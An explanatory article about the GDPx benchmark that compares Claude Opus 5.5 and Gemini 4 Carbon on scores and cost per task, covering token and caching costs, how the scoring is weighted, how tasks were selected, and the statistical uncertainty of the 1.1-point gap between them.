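# Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon on the GDPx benchmark: scores and cost per task

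## September and October 2026: the two models and how their use is billed

GDPx is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 1 November 2026. Its tasks come from difficult professional work in fields such as chip design and biology. Claude Opus 5.5, made by the American company Anthropic, came first at launch with 12.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 10.9%. Opus 5.5 cost about $51 per task and Carbon about $16, although the two models have the same standard price per unit of text. Their costs can differ because of how AI agents work and what their makers charge for.

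### Agents, harnesses and tokens

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, files or a browser. An agent checking a company's accounts might open a spreadsheet, run a calculation, find that two totals don't match, search the filings for the reason and then write its answer.

The model produces only text, so it cannot open the spreadsheet by itself. The software around it, called the harness, lists the available tools for the model, carries out the requests the model writes, passes back the results and determines when the run ends. Anthropic's harness for programming is Claude Code, and Google has one named Antigravity CLI. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, runs its tests of office work in a neutral harness, its own open-source Stirrup.

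A test result therefore measures a model and its harness together. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) scored Opus 5.5 at 62 and Carbon at 59 as coding agents, but Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code and Carbon ran in Antigravity CLI. The different harnesses may account for some of the three-point gap.

Models take in and produce text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and their makers quote prices per million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form is about 125,000. A model's context window is the most it can take in at once. Opus 5.5 and Carbon both have a window of one million tokens, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* equates to about 1,500 A4 pages.

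Each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and can change it from one model to the next. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude models from 4.7 onwards use a newer tokenizer that makes roughly 30% more tokens from the same text. Reading the same page can therefore cost different amounts on two models with the same price per million tokens.

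Reasoning effort also affects the bill. Current models write out intermediate reasoning, or "thinking", before they act, and the effort setting controls how much they write. Customers pay for this text even if they never read it. The price list in eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* counts thinking as output, the most expensive kind of token. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* lists five effort settings for Opus 5, the model before Opus 5.5: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Customers can no longer turn thinking off in Opus 5.5, according to Vonk's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

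Higher effort settings usually produce better work, with diminishing returns. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) rates Opus 5 at several settings on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by agents. It uses the Elo scale, which chess players use to turn wins and losses into a number. Opus 5 scored 1606 at high, 1693 at xhigh and 1720 at max, a gain of 87 points and then 27. The Decoder warns that higher effort can even cost more and perform worse. Scores and costs are therefore hard to interpret without the effort setting, and "high" on a Google model is not equivalent to "high" on an Anthropic model.

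### Why an agent rereads its history

A model keeps no memory between steps, so at every step the harness has to send it the whole history of the run, including the instructions, everything the model has written and every tool result. Each step adds the model's latest action and its result to the history, so the model receives a longer input at the next step.

The rereading adds up quickly. Suppose that each step adds *d* tokens to the history and that the run lasts *n* steps. At step *k* the model rereads the (*k* − 1) × *d* tokens from the earlier steps, so over the whole run it rereads

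*d* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 tokens.

Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the amount of rereading. A long document early in a run also adds rereading, and it is billed again at every later step.

Caching makes long runs affordable. The model's maker stores the history in processed form and charges much less than the full input price when the next step needs it again. Anthropic has three input prices for Opus 5.5. Ordinary new input costs $4 per million tokens. Adding new text to the cache, called a cache write, costs $5 per million, or 25% more. Reading the stored text back, called a cache read, costs $0.20 per million, or 5% of the ordinary price.

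Writing the 125,000-token research paper to the cache costs about $0.63, and rereading it costs 2.5 cents at each later step. After 25 more steps, the rereading has cost as much as the initial write.

The stored copy lasts five minutes, and every read renews it. Anthropic also sells a one-hour version at $8 per million tokens written. If an agent with a history of 250,000 tokens waits ten minutes for slow professional software to finish a simulation, the five-minute copy expires, and storing the history again costs $1.25 instead of the 5 cents a cache read would have cost.

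### The bill for one run

The model bill for a run has four parts:

bill = (new input × input price) + (cache writes × write price) + (cache reads × read price) + (output × output price)

Each token counts under only one heading per step. For example, text written to the cache counts as a cache write and not also as new input. Some tools add small charges, such as Anthropic's $10 per 1,000 web searches.

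Here is an illustrative run at Opus 5.5's prices. The token counts are invented.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 20 million | $0.20 | $4.00 |
| Cache writes | 0.5 million | $5 | $2.50 |
| Output | 0.3 million | $20 | $6.00 |
| Total | | | $12.50 |

A run of about 80 steps would produce these counts. At each step, the model writes 3,750 tokens of thinking and tool instructions and gets back a result of 2,500 tokens, the length of a web page. The history therefore grows by 6,250 tokens a step and reaches half a million by the end. By the formula above, the model rereads nearly 20 million tokens over the run.

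Cache reads make up 96% of the tokens in this run but 32% of the bill, while output makes up under 2% of the tokens and almost half of the bill. Without caching, the same run would cost $88.

A model with lower token prices can still cost more per task. Suppose a second model does the same task at exactly half Opus 5.5's price for every kind of token, but works less directly and needs 160 steps of the same size, enough to fill a window of one million tokens. Its output and cache writes double, and its cache reads quadruple to about 80 million tokens. The run would cost about $32.90 at Opus 5.5's prices, so it costs $16.45 at half those prices, about a third more than the first run's $12.50.

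Opus 4.7, for example, cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder, although Anthropic charged the same rates for both. Opus 4.7 introduced a new tokenizer, which probably explains much of the rise. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $17.79 for Opus 5 at max effort and $22.30 for Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Every token price for Opus 5 was half of Fable 5's, but Opus 5 cost only 20% less per task. If both bills used list prices, Opus 5 must have used roughly 1.6 times as many tokens, weighted by price.

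A run's token count doesn't include the cost of fixing a failure. Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, tells buyers to ask how many tokens, retries and human corrections a finished job takes. If a cheap run fails, the buyer may have to pay for a second run or have a person repair the result.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the first model in its Claude 5.5 family, on 22 September 2026. The company sells its models in tiers. Haiku is the small, cheap model, Sonnet is for most everyday business use, Opus is for complex reasoning and long agent work, and Fable costs more than Opus. A fifth line, Mythos, costs the same as Fable but is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified.

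Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the new model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 for most work. Fable 5.1 was then the company's top model on general sale, and cost two and a half times as much per token for both input and output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, makes the slightly more cautious claim that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on "many evaluations". BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company called Opus 5.5 its most powerful model to date.

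Anthropic's main claims were about coding and office work done by agents. It cited an early tester who used the model to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, which Anthropic thought would have taken a team of engineers weeks. It also reported that the model had the best results of any so far on its automated behavioural audit, which tests for unwanted conduct in thousands of simulated situations.

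Anthropic stated that typical workloads would cost about 40% less on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, partly because it had cut prices by 20% for input, output and cache writes and by 60% for cache reads. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives the company's other reason, that the model needs fewer tokens to finish a task.

The 40% is an average over workloads that Anthropic considers typical, at default settings. How much a particular customer saves depends heavily on caching. If token counts stay the same, a job with no cache reads becomes 20% cheaper, and one consisting only of cache reads would become 60% cheaper. The illustrative run would have cost $20.63 at Opus 5's prices, so the price cuts alone save 39%. In *Claude Opus 5.5 の「40%安い」は、キャッシュの当たり方で24%にも59%にもなった*, the Japanese developer suwa_nobu calculated savings from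 24% to 59%, depending on how the cache was used.

The price cut on cache reads matters most in long agent runs. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* describes cache reads as a large share of the cost of such work, and in the illustrative run they would have been nearly half of the bill at Opus 5's prices. We can't tell from any of this what Opus 5.5 costs on an unusually hard task at a high effort setting, where a model may think for much longer than it does by default.

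### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, five weeks after Opus 5.5 and four days before GDPx appeared. According to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026), access began with vetted cyber defenders through Google's Fairwind Program. Paying developers, businesses and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got the model on 10 November, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026).

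Carbon followed Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had also opened to selected users first. At standard prices, both models cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with cached input at $0.20. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the Intelligence Index, an average of nine tests that Artificial Analysis runs.

Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), describes the model as the company's strongest and as state of the art in cybersecurity and "long horizon" work (tasks that take many steps). For cybersecurity, Google cited a score of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of work on software vulnerabilities, and better results than rival models.

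Outside testing partly bore this out. Carbon entered the Intelligence Index in first place with 59 points, which Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* as a win over Opus 5.5. It had the best score on four of the nine tests. It was strongest in complex reasoning, factual knowledge and science, and weaker in coding and office work. On AA-Briefcase it reached 1609 Elo, 126 points above Argon but behind three other companies' models, Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro. GDPx sets long professional tasks across many fields, several of them scientific, so Carbon's ranking there could not have been predicted from these results.

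The table compares the two models' standard prices. The last row gives the cost of the illustrative run at those prices, based on its token counts.

| Price per million tokens | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $4 | $5 | $10 | $4 |
| Cache write (five minutes) | $5 | $6.25 | $12.50 | no separate price listed |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
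| Output | $20 | $25 | $50 | $20 |
| Illustrative run | $12.50 | $20.63 | $26.25 | about $12.00 |

The figure for Carbon assumes that Google bills new text at the ordinary input price when it first enters the cache. If it does, a run with the same tokens would cost about $12 on either model, with a difference of 50 cents. That difference is too small to explain the gap on GDPx. Google's temporary half price, which ran until 30 November, could account for some of the gap, and the rest would have to come from differences in the number and kinds of tokens the models used on the tasks.

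## 1 November 2026: how GDPx is built and scored

SemiAnalysis built GDPx to replace GDPval, a test of office work that OpenAI released on 25 September 2025. AI companies were still quoting results on GDPval or its offshoots more than a year later, as Anthropic did when it launched Opus 5.5. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the article that introduced the benchmark, calls GDPval "woefully inadequate" for current models.

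### What GDPval measured

OpenAI wanted to know how well AI models do the ordinary digital work of an economy. It chose the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP), including government, healthcare, manufacturing and real estate. Within each sector it took the highest-earning occupations that people do mostly on a computer, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. The test has 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations, or 1,320 in all. *GDPval*, OpenAI's paper on the test, reports that the tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience.

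*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of three such tests, summarises some of these tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a spreadsheet of prices and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. Professionals took an average of about seven hours per task.

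To grade GDPval work, an expert looked at the task and two unlabelled results, one from a model and one from a human professional, and decided which was better or called a tie. A model that wins about as often as it loses is therefore doing work of roughly professional quality. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%. Brand and Burnham judged GDPval the closest of their three benchmarks to saturation, the point at which the best models' scores are too high to distinguish between them.

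### SemiAnalysis's two objections

Kan and colleagues exaggerate somewhat when they argue that GDPval's tasks are out of date because OpenAI designed them before agents were "really even a thing". OpenAI gave its own models web search and a tool for running code, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more supporting software. But the tasks do suit an older way of working. The model gets one set of instructions, any files it needs and access to the web, and hands in its work once. As Brand and Burnham point out, it doesn't have to find its way around a messy collection of files and applications, so the tasks do little to test that skill.

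Running GDPval with agents only partly solves the problem. Artificial Analysis has agents do the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, and a panel of AI judges compares the results. On its leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 at xhigh effort scored 1741 Elo points, Carbon at high effort 1733 and Opus 5 at max effort 1730. The margins of error were about ±20 points, so the test could not separate these three models.

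Kan and colleagues also object to choosing occupations by their share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from sectors where the most capable models earn a high return, rather than from the economy as a whole, and conclude that a general benchmark should test models in those sectors. A follow-up article, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 26 November 2026), adds that many tasks already don't justify the price of Anthropic's newest Fable model.

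This argument depends on a revenue forecast, which SemiAnalysis states as a belief. Plausibly, a chip designer will pay $50 for a run that might find a costly flaw, and an office manager won't pay that for a routine letter. But cheap routine work could still bring in more money in total because there is so much more of it. GDPx would then cover the wrong domains by its own standard.

Broad coverage also has advantages that don't depend on where the revenue goes. OpenAI presents GDPval as a way to learn how models might help people in their everyday work. Far more people work in government, insurance and property than in chip design. Someone who wants to know how AI will affect employment, or whether a typical office should buy it, would learn more from GDPval's occupations than from GDPx's.

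A broad test can also be difficult. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, built the GDP.pdf test from documents used in ten fields, including insurance, real estate, construction and human resources. The top model in its ranking, GPT-5.5, met every requirement on only 25% of the tasks. SemiAnalysis could therefore have found hard tasks in the industries it left out, but it excluded them because it expects less frontier AI revenue there.

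### Domains, partners and tasks

GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 domains. SemiAnalysis made them with 14 data partners, each a company that specialises in one of the domains. SemiAnalysis deliberately omitted government, real estate and insurance, all of which GDPval covers.

Among the domains, quant trading is trading guided by mathematical models, recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI, and alignment is research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The table lists the partners named on the benchmark's website, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*. It also shows how much of the overall score depends on each partner's tasks, calculated using the scoring rule described below.

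| Domain | Data partners | Share of the GDPx score per partner |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Aria, Arcverex, Ergodex | 3.0% |
| Materials science | ValenceForge, Emulated | 4.5% |
| Cybersecurity | Arithmetic | 9.1% |
| Biology | LatchBio | 9.1% |
| Finance | Living Context | 9.1% |
| Legal | Chakra | 9.1% |
| Quant trading | Third Moment | 9.1% |
| Recursive self-improvement | Extrapolate | 9.1% |
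| Hardware design | Beautiful Machines | 9.1% |
| Alignment | Fleet | 9.1% |
| Software engineering | Datacurve | 9.1% |

Nine of the 11 domains, together worth 82% of the score, have only one partner each. The law result, for example, depends entirely on one company's judgment of which legal work is representative and difficult. If that company prefers a certain type of task or makes a systematic grading mistake, no other partner's tasks will reduce the effect.

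The list of domains also doesn't fully fit the revenue argument. AI developers mostly do RSI and alignment work for themselves, and its value lies more in better or safer models than in sales to customers. Yet SemiAnalysis gives alignment the same weight as software engineering, which is already a large market for AI. It may have good reasons to include RSI and alignment, since progress in either could matter a great deal.

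### How the score is calculated

SemiAnalysis runs each model three times on every task, and each attempt receives a grade between 0 and 1. Some domains use continuous grades, while others use binary ones, where an attempt earns 1 if it meets all the requirements and 0 otherwise. Finance and legal tasks have binary grades by default, although SemiAnalysis can also give partial credit for them.

The grades are then averaged in four steps:

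task result = (grade 1 + grade 2 + grade 3) / 3

partner result = sum of task results / number of the partner's tasks

domain result = sum of partner results / number of partners in the domain

GDPx score = sum of domain results / 11

The first step rewards reliability, since a model that solves a binary task on one attempt out of three earns a third of the credit. Counting the best of three attempts would produce much higher scores. For example, a model with a 12% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts about 32% of the time.

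The later steps determine how much each task matters. If a domain has *P* partners and one of them supplied *n* tasks, then each of that partner's tasks has a weight of

1 / (11 × *P* × *n*).

If every partner supplied 15 tasks, close to the real average of 14.7, a task in software engineering, which has one partner, would have a weight of 1 / (11 × 1 × 15), or about 0.61% of the total score. A task in chip design, which has three partners, would have a weight of 1 / (11 × 3 × 15), or about 0.20%. Solving one more software task on all three attempts would raise a model's score by 0.61 points, as much as solving three more chip design tasks. The 1.1-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Carbon equals the gain from fewer than two such software tasks.

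Task weights can also differ within a domain. If one chip design partner supplied 5 tasks and another 30, each of the first partner's tasks would count six times as much as each of the second's.

SemiAnalysis weights scores by domain, which keeps a field from counting more just because it has more partners. If all 206 tasks counted equally, chip design would make up more than a fifth of the test, because SemiAnalysis found three companies to work with in that field and each partner supplied 15 tasks. But weighting by domain also means that a few tasks in a one-partner domain can noticeably change a model's rank.

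### Why 12.0% is not 12% of the tasks

Very different numbers of completed tasks can produce the same GDPx score, so Opus 5.5's 12.0% doesn't necessarily mean that it completed 12% of the 206 tasks, or about 25.

A model that completed every software engineering task and nothing else would score 9.1%, because it would get 100% in one domain and 0% in the other ten. Assuming again that each partner supplied 15 tasks, it would have completed 15 tasks, about 7% of the benchmark. A model that completed every chip design task and nothing else would also score 9.1%, but it would have completed 45 tasks, more than a fifth of the benchmark.

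Repeated attempts and partial credit also make the score a less direct measure of how many tasks a model can complete. A model that solved 36% of the tasks in every domain, each on only one of three attempts, would score 12%. A model could also score 12% in a continuously graded domain without finishing any task, if it did a small part of each one correctly.

Scores can be much higher when partial credit is given. In Surge AI's test, GPT-5.5 met about 77% of the individual requirements but met every requirement on only 25% of the tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports a similar difference on SWE-CoWork, which places agents in a simulated software company. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change fixes the reported bug, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their 101 assignments.

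The difference is so large because a long task has many points at which a model can fail. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements will meet all ten only about 35% of the time.

Binary grading makes sense for some kinds of work. A contract with one badly wrong clause may be worse than no contract, and a client may not be able to find the mistake. Artificial Analysis is similarly strict on its own legal test. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the main score counts how many of three judges passed every requirement, and an answer with any significant invented claim gets zero for that task.

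SemiAnalysis averages GDPx's binary and continuous domains together as though a score of 10% meant the same thing in both. A domain that gives partial credit tends to produce higher scores, and often larger differences between models, than an equally difficult one that doesn't. It can therefore influence the ranking more, even though its official weight is the same.

Finance and law are the extreme case, with Kan and colleagues reporting that nearly every model scored exactly zero in both. These domains make up two elevenths of the score but barely separated the models at launch. A model with zero in both needs an average of 14.7% in the other nine domains to reach 12.0% overall.

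### Tasks chosen for their difficulty

SemiAnalysis wanted tasks that are hard for today's best models. Kan and colleagues discuss what it takes to make a finance or cybersecurity task that models such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 solve less than 20% of the time. If every task in a test with binary grades meets that standard, any model used to set it must score below 20%. A low score at launch then largely reflects how the tasks were selected, and Opus 5.5's score of 12.0% isn't the share of professional work it can do.

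GDPx left models room to improve, and within the month newer models had scored well above 12.0%. The follow-up article contrasts it with benchmarks on which the top model scores over 50% on the first day, and which soon stop distinguishing between new releases.

Selecting tasks for difficulty can also distort a comparison between models. For example, two equally good models, A and B, might each solve 30 of 100 draft tasks, with 20 solved by both. If the test's makers try the drafts only on A and discard every task it solves, 70 tasks remain. A then scores zero, while B solves 10 of the 70 and scores 14%.

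This could affect the comparison between Opus 5.5 and Carbon. Opus 5.5 had been on sale for almost six weeks when GDPx came out, whereas Google had announced Carbon only four days before. If the data partners used Opus 5.5 but not Carbon to decide which tasks were hard enough, the selection would have favoured Carbon, and Opus 5.5's real lead would be larger than 1.1 points. The size of any such effect depends on which models the partners used and how many tasks they rejected.

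Luck also affects this kind of selection. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time, so a partner that tried each draft only three times would keep many tasks that are easier than they looked.

Difficult tasks may also be less typical of real work. Brand and Burnham raise this problem about APEX-Agents, the company Mercor's test of banking, consulting and legal work. Its creators used AI models to help make the tasks harder. In one task, the agent has to find the right documents among files about unrelated companies and work out the value of payments to shareholders if a company converts into a property investment trust. Professionals wrote and reviewed these tasks, but Brand and Burnham could not tell how far the extra difficulty had made them unrepresentative. The same uncertainty applies to GDPx, because a task can be realistic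 in every detail and still be one that a professional would meet only once a year.

### SemiAnalysis' account of quality control

A task can be hard because it demands skill, or because it is flawed, with ambiguous instructions, missing files it depends on or a wrong answer key. Kan and colleagues say that many popular benchmarks contain unfair tasks. They guard against this mainly by having domain specialists build the tasks, since only someone who knows the field can tell whether a task is hard for the right reasons. The follow-up article similarly describes working with 14 partners to make the tasks representative of their fields.

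This is a sensible approach, but experts can still make mistakes. When nearly every model gets zero on finance and legal tasks, the tasks may be difficult, or the grading may depend on something the instructions never mention. The scores look the same in both cases. Partial grading helps to distinguish them because it shows whether the models are getting most of the work right and failing on one or two requirements, which someone could then examine.

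A trial with human professionals would be stronger evidence. OpenAI had experts complete the GDPval tasks, and Mercor had them complete a sample of APEX-Agents. If a good lawyer can finish a GDPx legal task in a day, the task is fair and the models' failure is informative. All 20 entries on the GDPx leaderboard are AI models, so it has no human score for comparison.

Kan and colleagues also support the ranking by saying they were "pleasantly surprised" by how well it matched their own impression of the models. People who use many models every day may well notice if a ranking is badly wrong. But SemiAnalysis applies this check unevenly. When many users on social media later disagreed with its rankings, SemiAnalysis argued in a follow-up article that most of them weren't working on problems hard enough to reveal the difference. That may be true, but if users' impressions can support a benchmark,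 this disagreement should count at least a little against it.

### The data partners' business interests

Kan and colleagues credit much of the recent improvement in specialised benchmarks to start-ups that make reinforcement learning environments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and software strengthens the behaviour that earns good grades. An environment supplies the tasks, the tools and the grading. A benchmark task for agents needs the same three parts, so a company that can make training environments can usually make benchmark tasks too. AI developers are the obvious customers for the environments.

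If a GDPx partner also sells environments to Anthropic or Google, the buyer may have trained its model on tasks much like those in the test. This could happen even if the partner keeps the test tasks secret, because the same people may write and grade both sets in the same way. In a one-partner domain, such training would affect 9.1% of the score. The improvement might reflect real skill that carries over to customers' work, or familiarity with one company's tasks. Tasks from a second partner in the same domain would help to distinguish between the two.

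A seller of training environments also has a commercial reason to publish tasks that leading models fail, because it can use them to advertise what its products could teach. This is a reason for partners to disclose which AI developers they supply, though it is not evidence that any partner made its tasks unfair. The partner list on the GDPx site gives only each company's name and field.

### What outsiders can check

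Anyone with the 11 domain results can recompute a model's overall score or see how different weights would change the ranking. SemiAnalysis shows results by domain on its site, which also has sections for the domains and for individual attempts ("rollouts"). Its launch article, which explains the work with the partners, is for paying subscribers.

To judge whether a task is fair, readers need its instructions, files and grading rules, and preferably some of the models' attempts. When tasks are public, outsiders can check them. Brand and Burnham examined GDPval's 220 public tasks and found two that relied on web sources that were no longer accessible. They also found that about 5% of the tasks assumed a date that had already passed, so a model could look up events it was supposed to predict. But public tasks can end up in a model's training data, so test makers often release only a small sample.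 Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, has 240 tasks, of which 10 are public.

Outsiders would also want to know about the harness, because an unsuitable one can hold models back, as Brand and Burnham describe. Remote Labor Index at first gave agents one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Some design programs did not run on the test computers, so the agents had to use weaker substitutes. Chip and hardware designers also rely on specialised software, so an agent's results in those domains will partly depend on which programs it has and how easily it can operate them.

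The GDPx leaderboard lists "Claude Opus 5.5" and "Gemini 4 Carbon" without a harness, effort setting or margin of error. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, labels its GDPval entry for Carbon "High" and gives a margin of error with the score. Without the effort settings, readers can't tell whether SemiAnalysis ran Opus 5.5 and Carbon at comparable effort. If Opus 5.5 ran at a higher setting, that could explain some of its lead and some of its much higher cost.

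## The launch scores: 12.0% against 10.9%, overall and by domain

At launch, Opus 5.5 scored 1.1 percentage points higher than Carbon, which scored 1.3 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table lists the eight highest scores from Kan and colleagues' GDPx leaderboard.

| Rank | Model | Company | GDPx score | Points behind Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 12.0% | |
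| 2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10.9% | 1.1 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.6% | 2.4 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 9.0% | 3.0 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 8.5% | 3.5 |
| 6 | GPT 6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 8.4% | 3.6 |
| 7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 8.2% | 3.8 |
| 8 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 7.3% | 4.7 |

No gap between adjacent models in the top eight is larger than the 1.3 points between Carbon and Astra. Meta's Muse Wonder (6.8%), DeepSeek 4.1 Flash (5.4%) and Grok 4.7 (3.9%) rank further down.

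Anthropic had presented Opus 5.5 as roughly equal to Fable 5.1 on most work, but Opus 5.5 scored 3.5 points higher on GDPx. Grok 4.7 and Muse Wonder both beat Carbon on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of office work, but finished well behind it on GDPx. A model's rank on ordinary office work evidently doesn't predict its rank on GDPx well.

The press described the result as close. TecStudio's *Gemini 4 Carbon perde por pouco para Claude em benchmark* (2026) says in its headline that Carbon "loses by a little" to Claude, and HelenTech's *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位。1 タスクあたりのコストは 16 ドル強* also calls the margin slim. TecStudio adds that Carbon beat both Opus 5.5 and Astra in several of the tests Google published when it announced Carbon.

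### Which model won which domain

In the launch article, Kan and colleagues name the winners of most domains and describe some margins, but they give no domain scores in the text. The scale of the site's domain chart ends at 40%, so probably no model scored higher than that in any domain. The table combines their account with TecStudio's report on cybersecurity.

| Domain | Best model at launch | Opus 5.5 or Carbon ahead? |
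|---|---|---|
| Quant trading | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
| Hardware design | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
| Chip design | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
| Biology | Carbon | Carbon |
| Software engineering | Carbon, narrowly | Carbon |
| Cybersecurity | Muse Wonder Full, by a clear margin | Carbon |
| Recursive self-improvement | GPT-6 Astra, by a clear margin | not stated |
| Materials science | GPT-6 Astra | not stated |
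| Alignment | not stated | not stated |
| Finance | nearly every model at zero | probably level |
| Legal | nearly every model at zero | probably level |

Opus 5.5 therefore scored higher than Carbon in at least three domains and lower in at least three. The overall gap is 1.1 points because larger differences in both directions partly cancel out.

Opus 5.5's lead of 1.1 points in the average of 11 domains is a lead of about 12 points in their sum. If Carbon had been ahead by 10 points in biology, 8 in cybersecurity and 2 in software engineering (these figures are invented), Opus 5.5 would have needed a combined lead of about 32 points in the other domains to finish 1.1 points ahead overall. Its wins must have been larger than Carbon's, or it must also have outscored Carbon in alignment or in some of the domains that Astra won.

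The domain results matter more to a buyer than the overall ranking. A chip design firm has good reason to try Opus 5.5 first, and a biology laboratory has good reason to start with Carbon.

Kan and colleagues think Carbon likely won in biology because weaker safety filters block fewer of its attempts. But Carbon also came first on Terminal-Bench-Science, part of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, so it may simply be good at science.

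In software engineering, other tests put the models in the opposite order. On FrontierCode v1.1, a coding test that Artificial Analysis runs, Opus 5.5 scored 56% and Carbon 51%, though the two models ran in different harnesses and at different effort settings. These results suggest that the models are close in coding and that the order depends on the tasks and the software around the model.

### What the zeros do to the average

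A model that gets zero in both finance and law can score at most 81.8% overall, even if it completes every task in the other nine domains.

If Opus 5.5 and Carbon both scored zero in these two domains, they averaged 14.7% and 13.3% in the other nine, a gap of about 1.3 points. Including the zeros narrows the gap to 1.1 points. The zeros lower the overall score of every model that scored zero in both domains by the same proportion, 18%, so they don't change the order of those models.

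Because grading is binary, the zeros also hide differences in ability. Opus 5.5 may be much better or much worse than Carbon at legal work, and the launch scores would not show it.

When there are few tasks, a model can also score zero by chance on work it can sometimes do. If the legal partner supplied 15 tasks, a model that can solve 5% of such work would still fail all 15 about 46% of the time.

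### How small the 1.1-point gap is

Carbon would have scored higher than Opus if it had solved two more tasks on all three attempts (six attempts out of 618) in a one-partner domain with 15 tasks.

The order of the two models could also depend on the choice of domains. If Opus 5.5 led Carbon by more than 12 points in any one domain, such as hardware design, Carbon would have come first without that domain. Adding a twelfth domain in which Carbon led by more than 12 points would also have reversed the order. SemiAnalysis had reasons for its list, but someone else could reasonably have dropped a domain or added one.

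### A rough estimate of the error

Even with the domains fixed, luck affects a score in two ways. A model may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. The 206 tasks are also a sample of the difficult work in these fields, and a different sample would suit some models better and others worse.

The leaderboard has no error bars, and Kan and colleagues don't mention statistical uncertainty when they interpret the launch ranking. The estimates below, which are not SemiAnalysis' own, use the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited number of similar tasks.

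Suppose that each of the 11 domains has 19 tasks, close to the real average of 18.7, that grading is binary and that a model succeeds 12% of the time. If its three attempts at a task always have the same result, the second and third attempts add no information, and the standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / (11 × 19)) = 0.022, or about 2.2 points.

At the other extreme, every task is equally hard for the model and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. There are then three times as many useful observations:

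√(0.12 × 0.88 / (11 × 19 × 3)) = 0.013, or about 1.3 points.

The true standard error is probably in between, because a model solves some tasks reliably, some occasionally and most never. If *r* is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, the standard error is the 2.2-point figure multiplied by √((1 + 2*r*) / 3). The table shows it for three values of *r*. The last column shows what the standard error of the gap between Opus 5.5 and Carbon would be if SemiAnalysis had tested them on separate sets of tasks.

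| Attempts at the same task | Correlation | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the gap, separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 1 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Partly agree | 0.5 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Independent | 0 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |

The 1.1-point gap is smaller than every figure in the last column. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as more than chance.

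More realistic assumptions change the error only slightly. With 15 tasks from each partner, zeros in finance and law, and a success rate of 14.7% elsewhere, it rises from 2.2 points to 2.3. Partial credit would lower it somewhat, since grades between 0 and 1 vary less than grades that are always 0 or 1.

### Why testing on the same tasks helps

Opus 5.5 and Carbon did the same 206 tasks, so the last column of the table overstates the uncertainty about the gap. If the sample contains many unusually hard chip design tasks, both models' scores fall, and the difference between them changes less than either score does.

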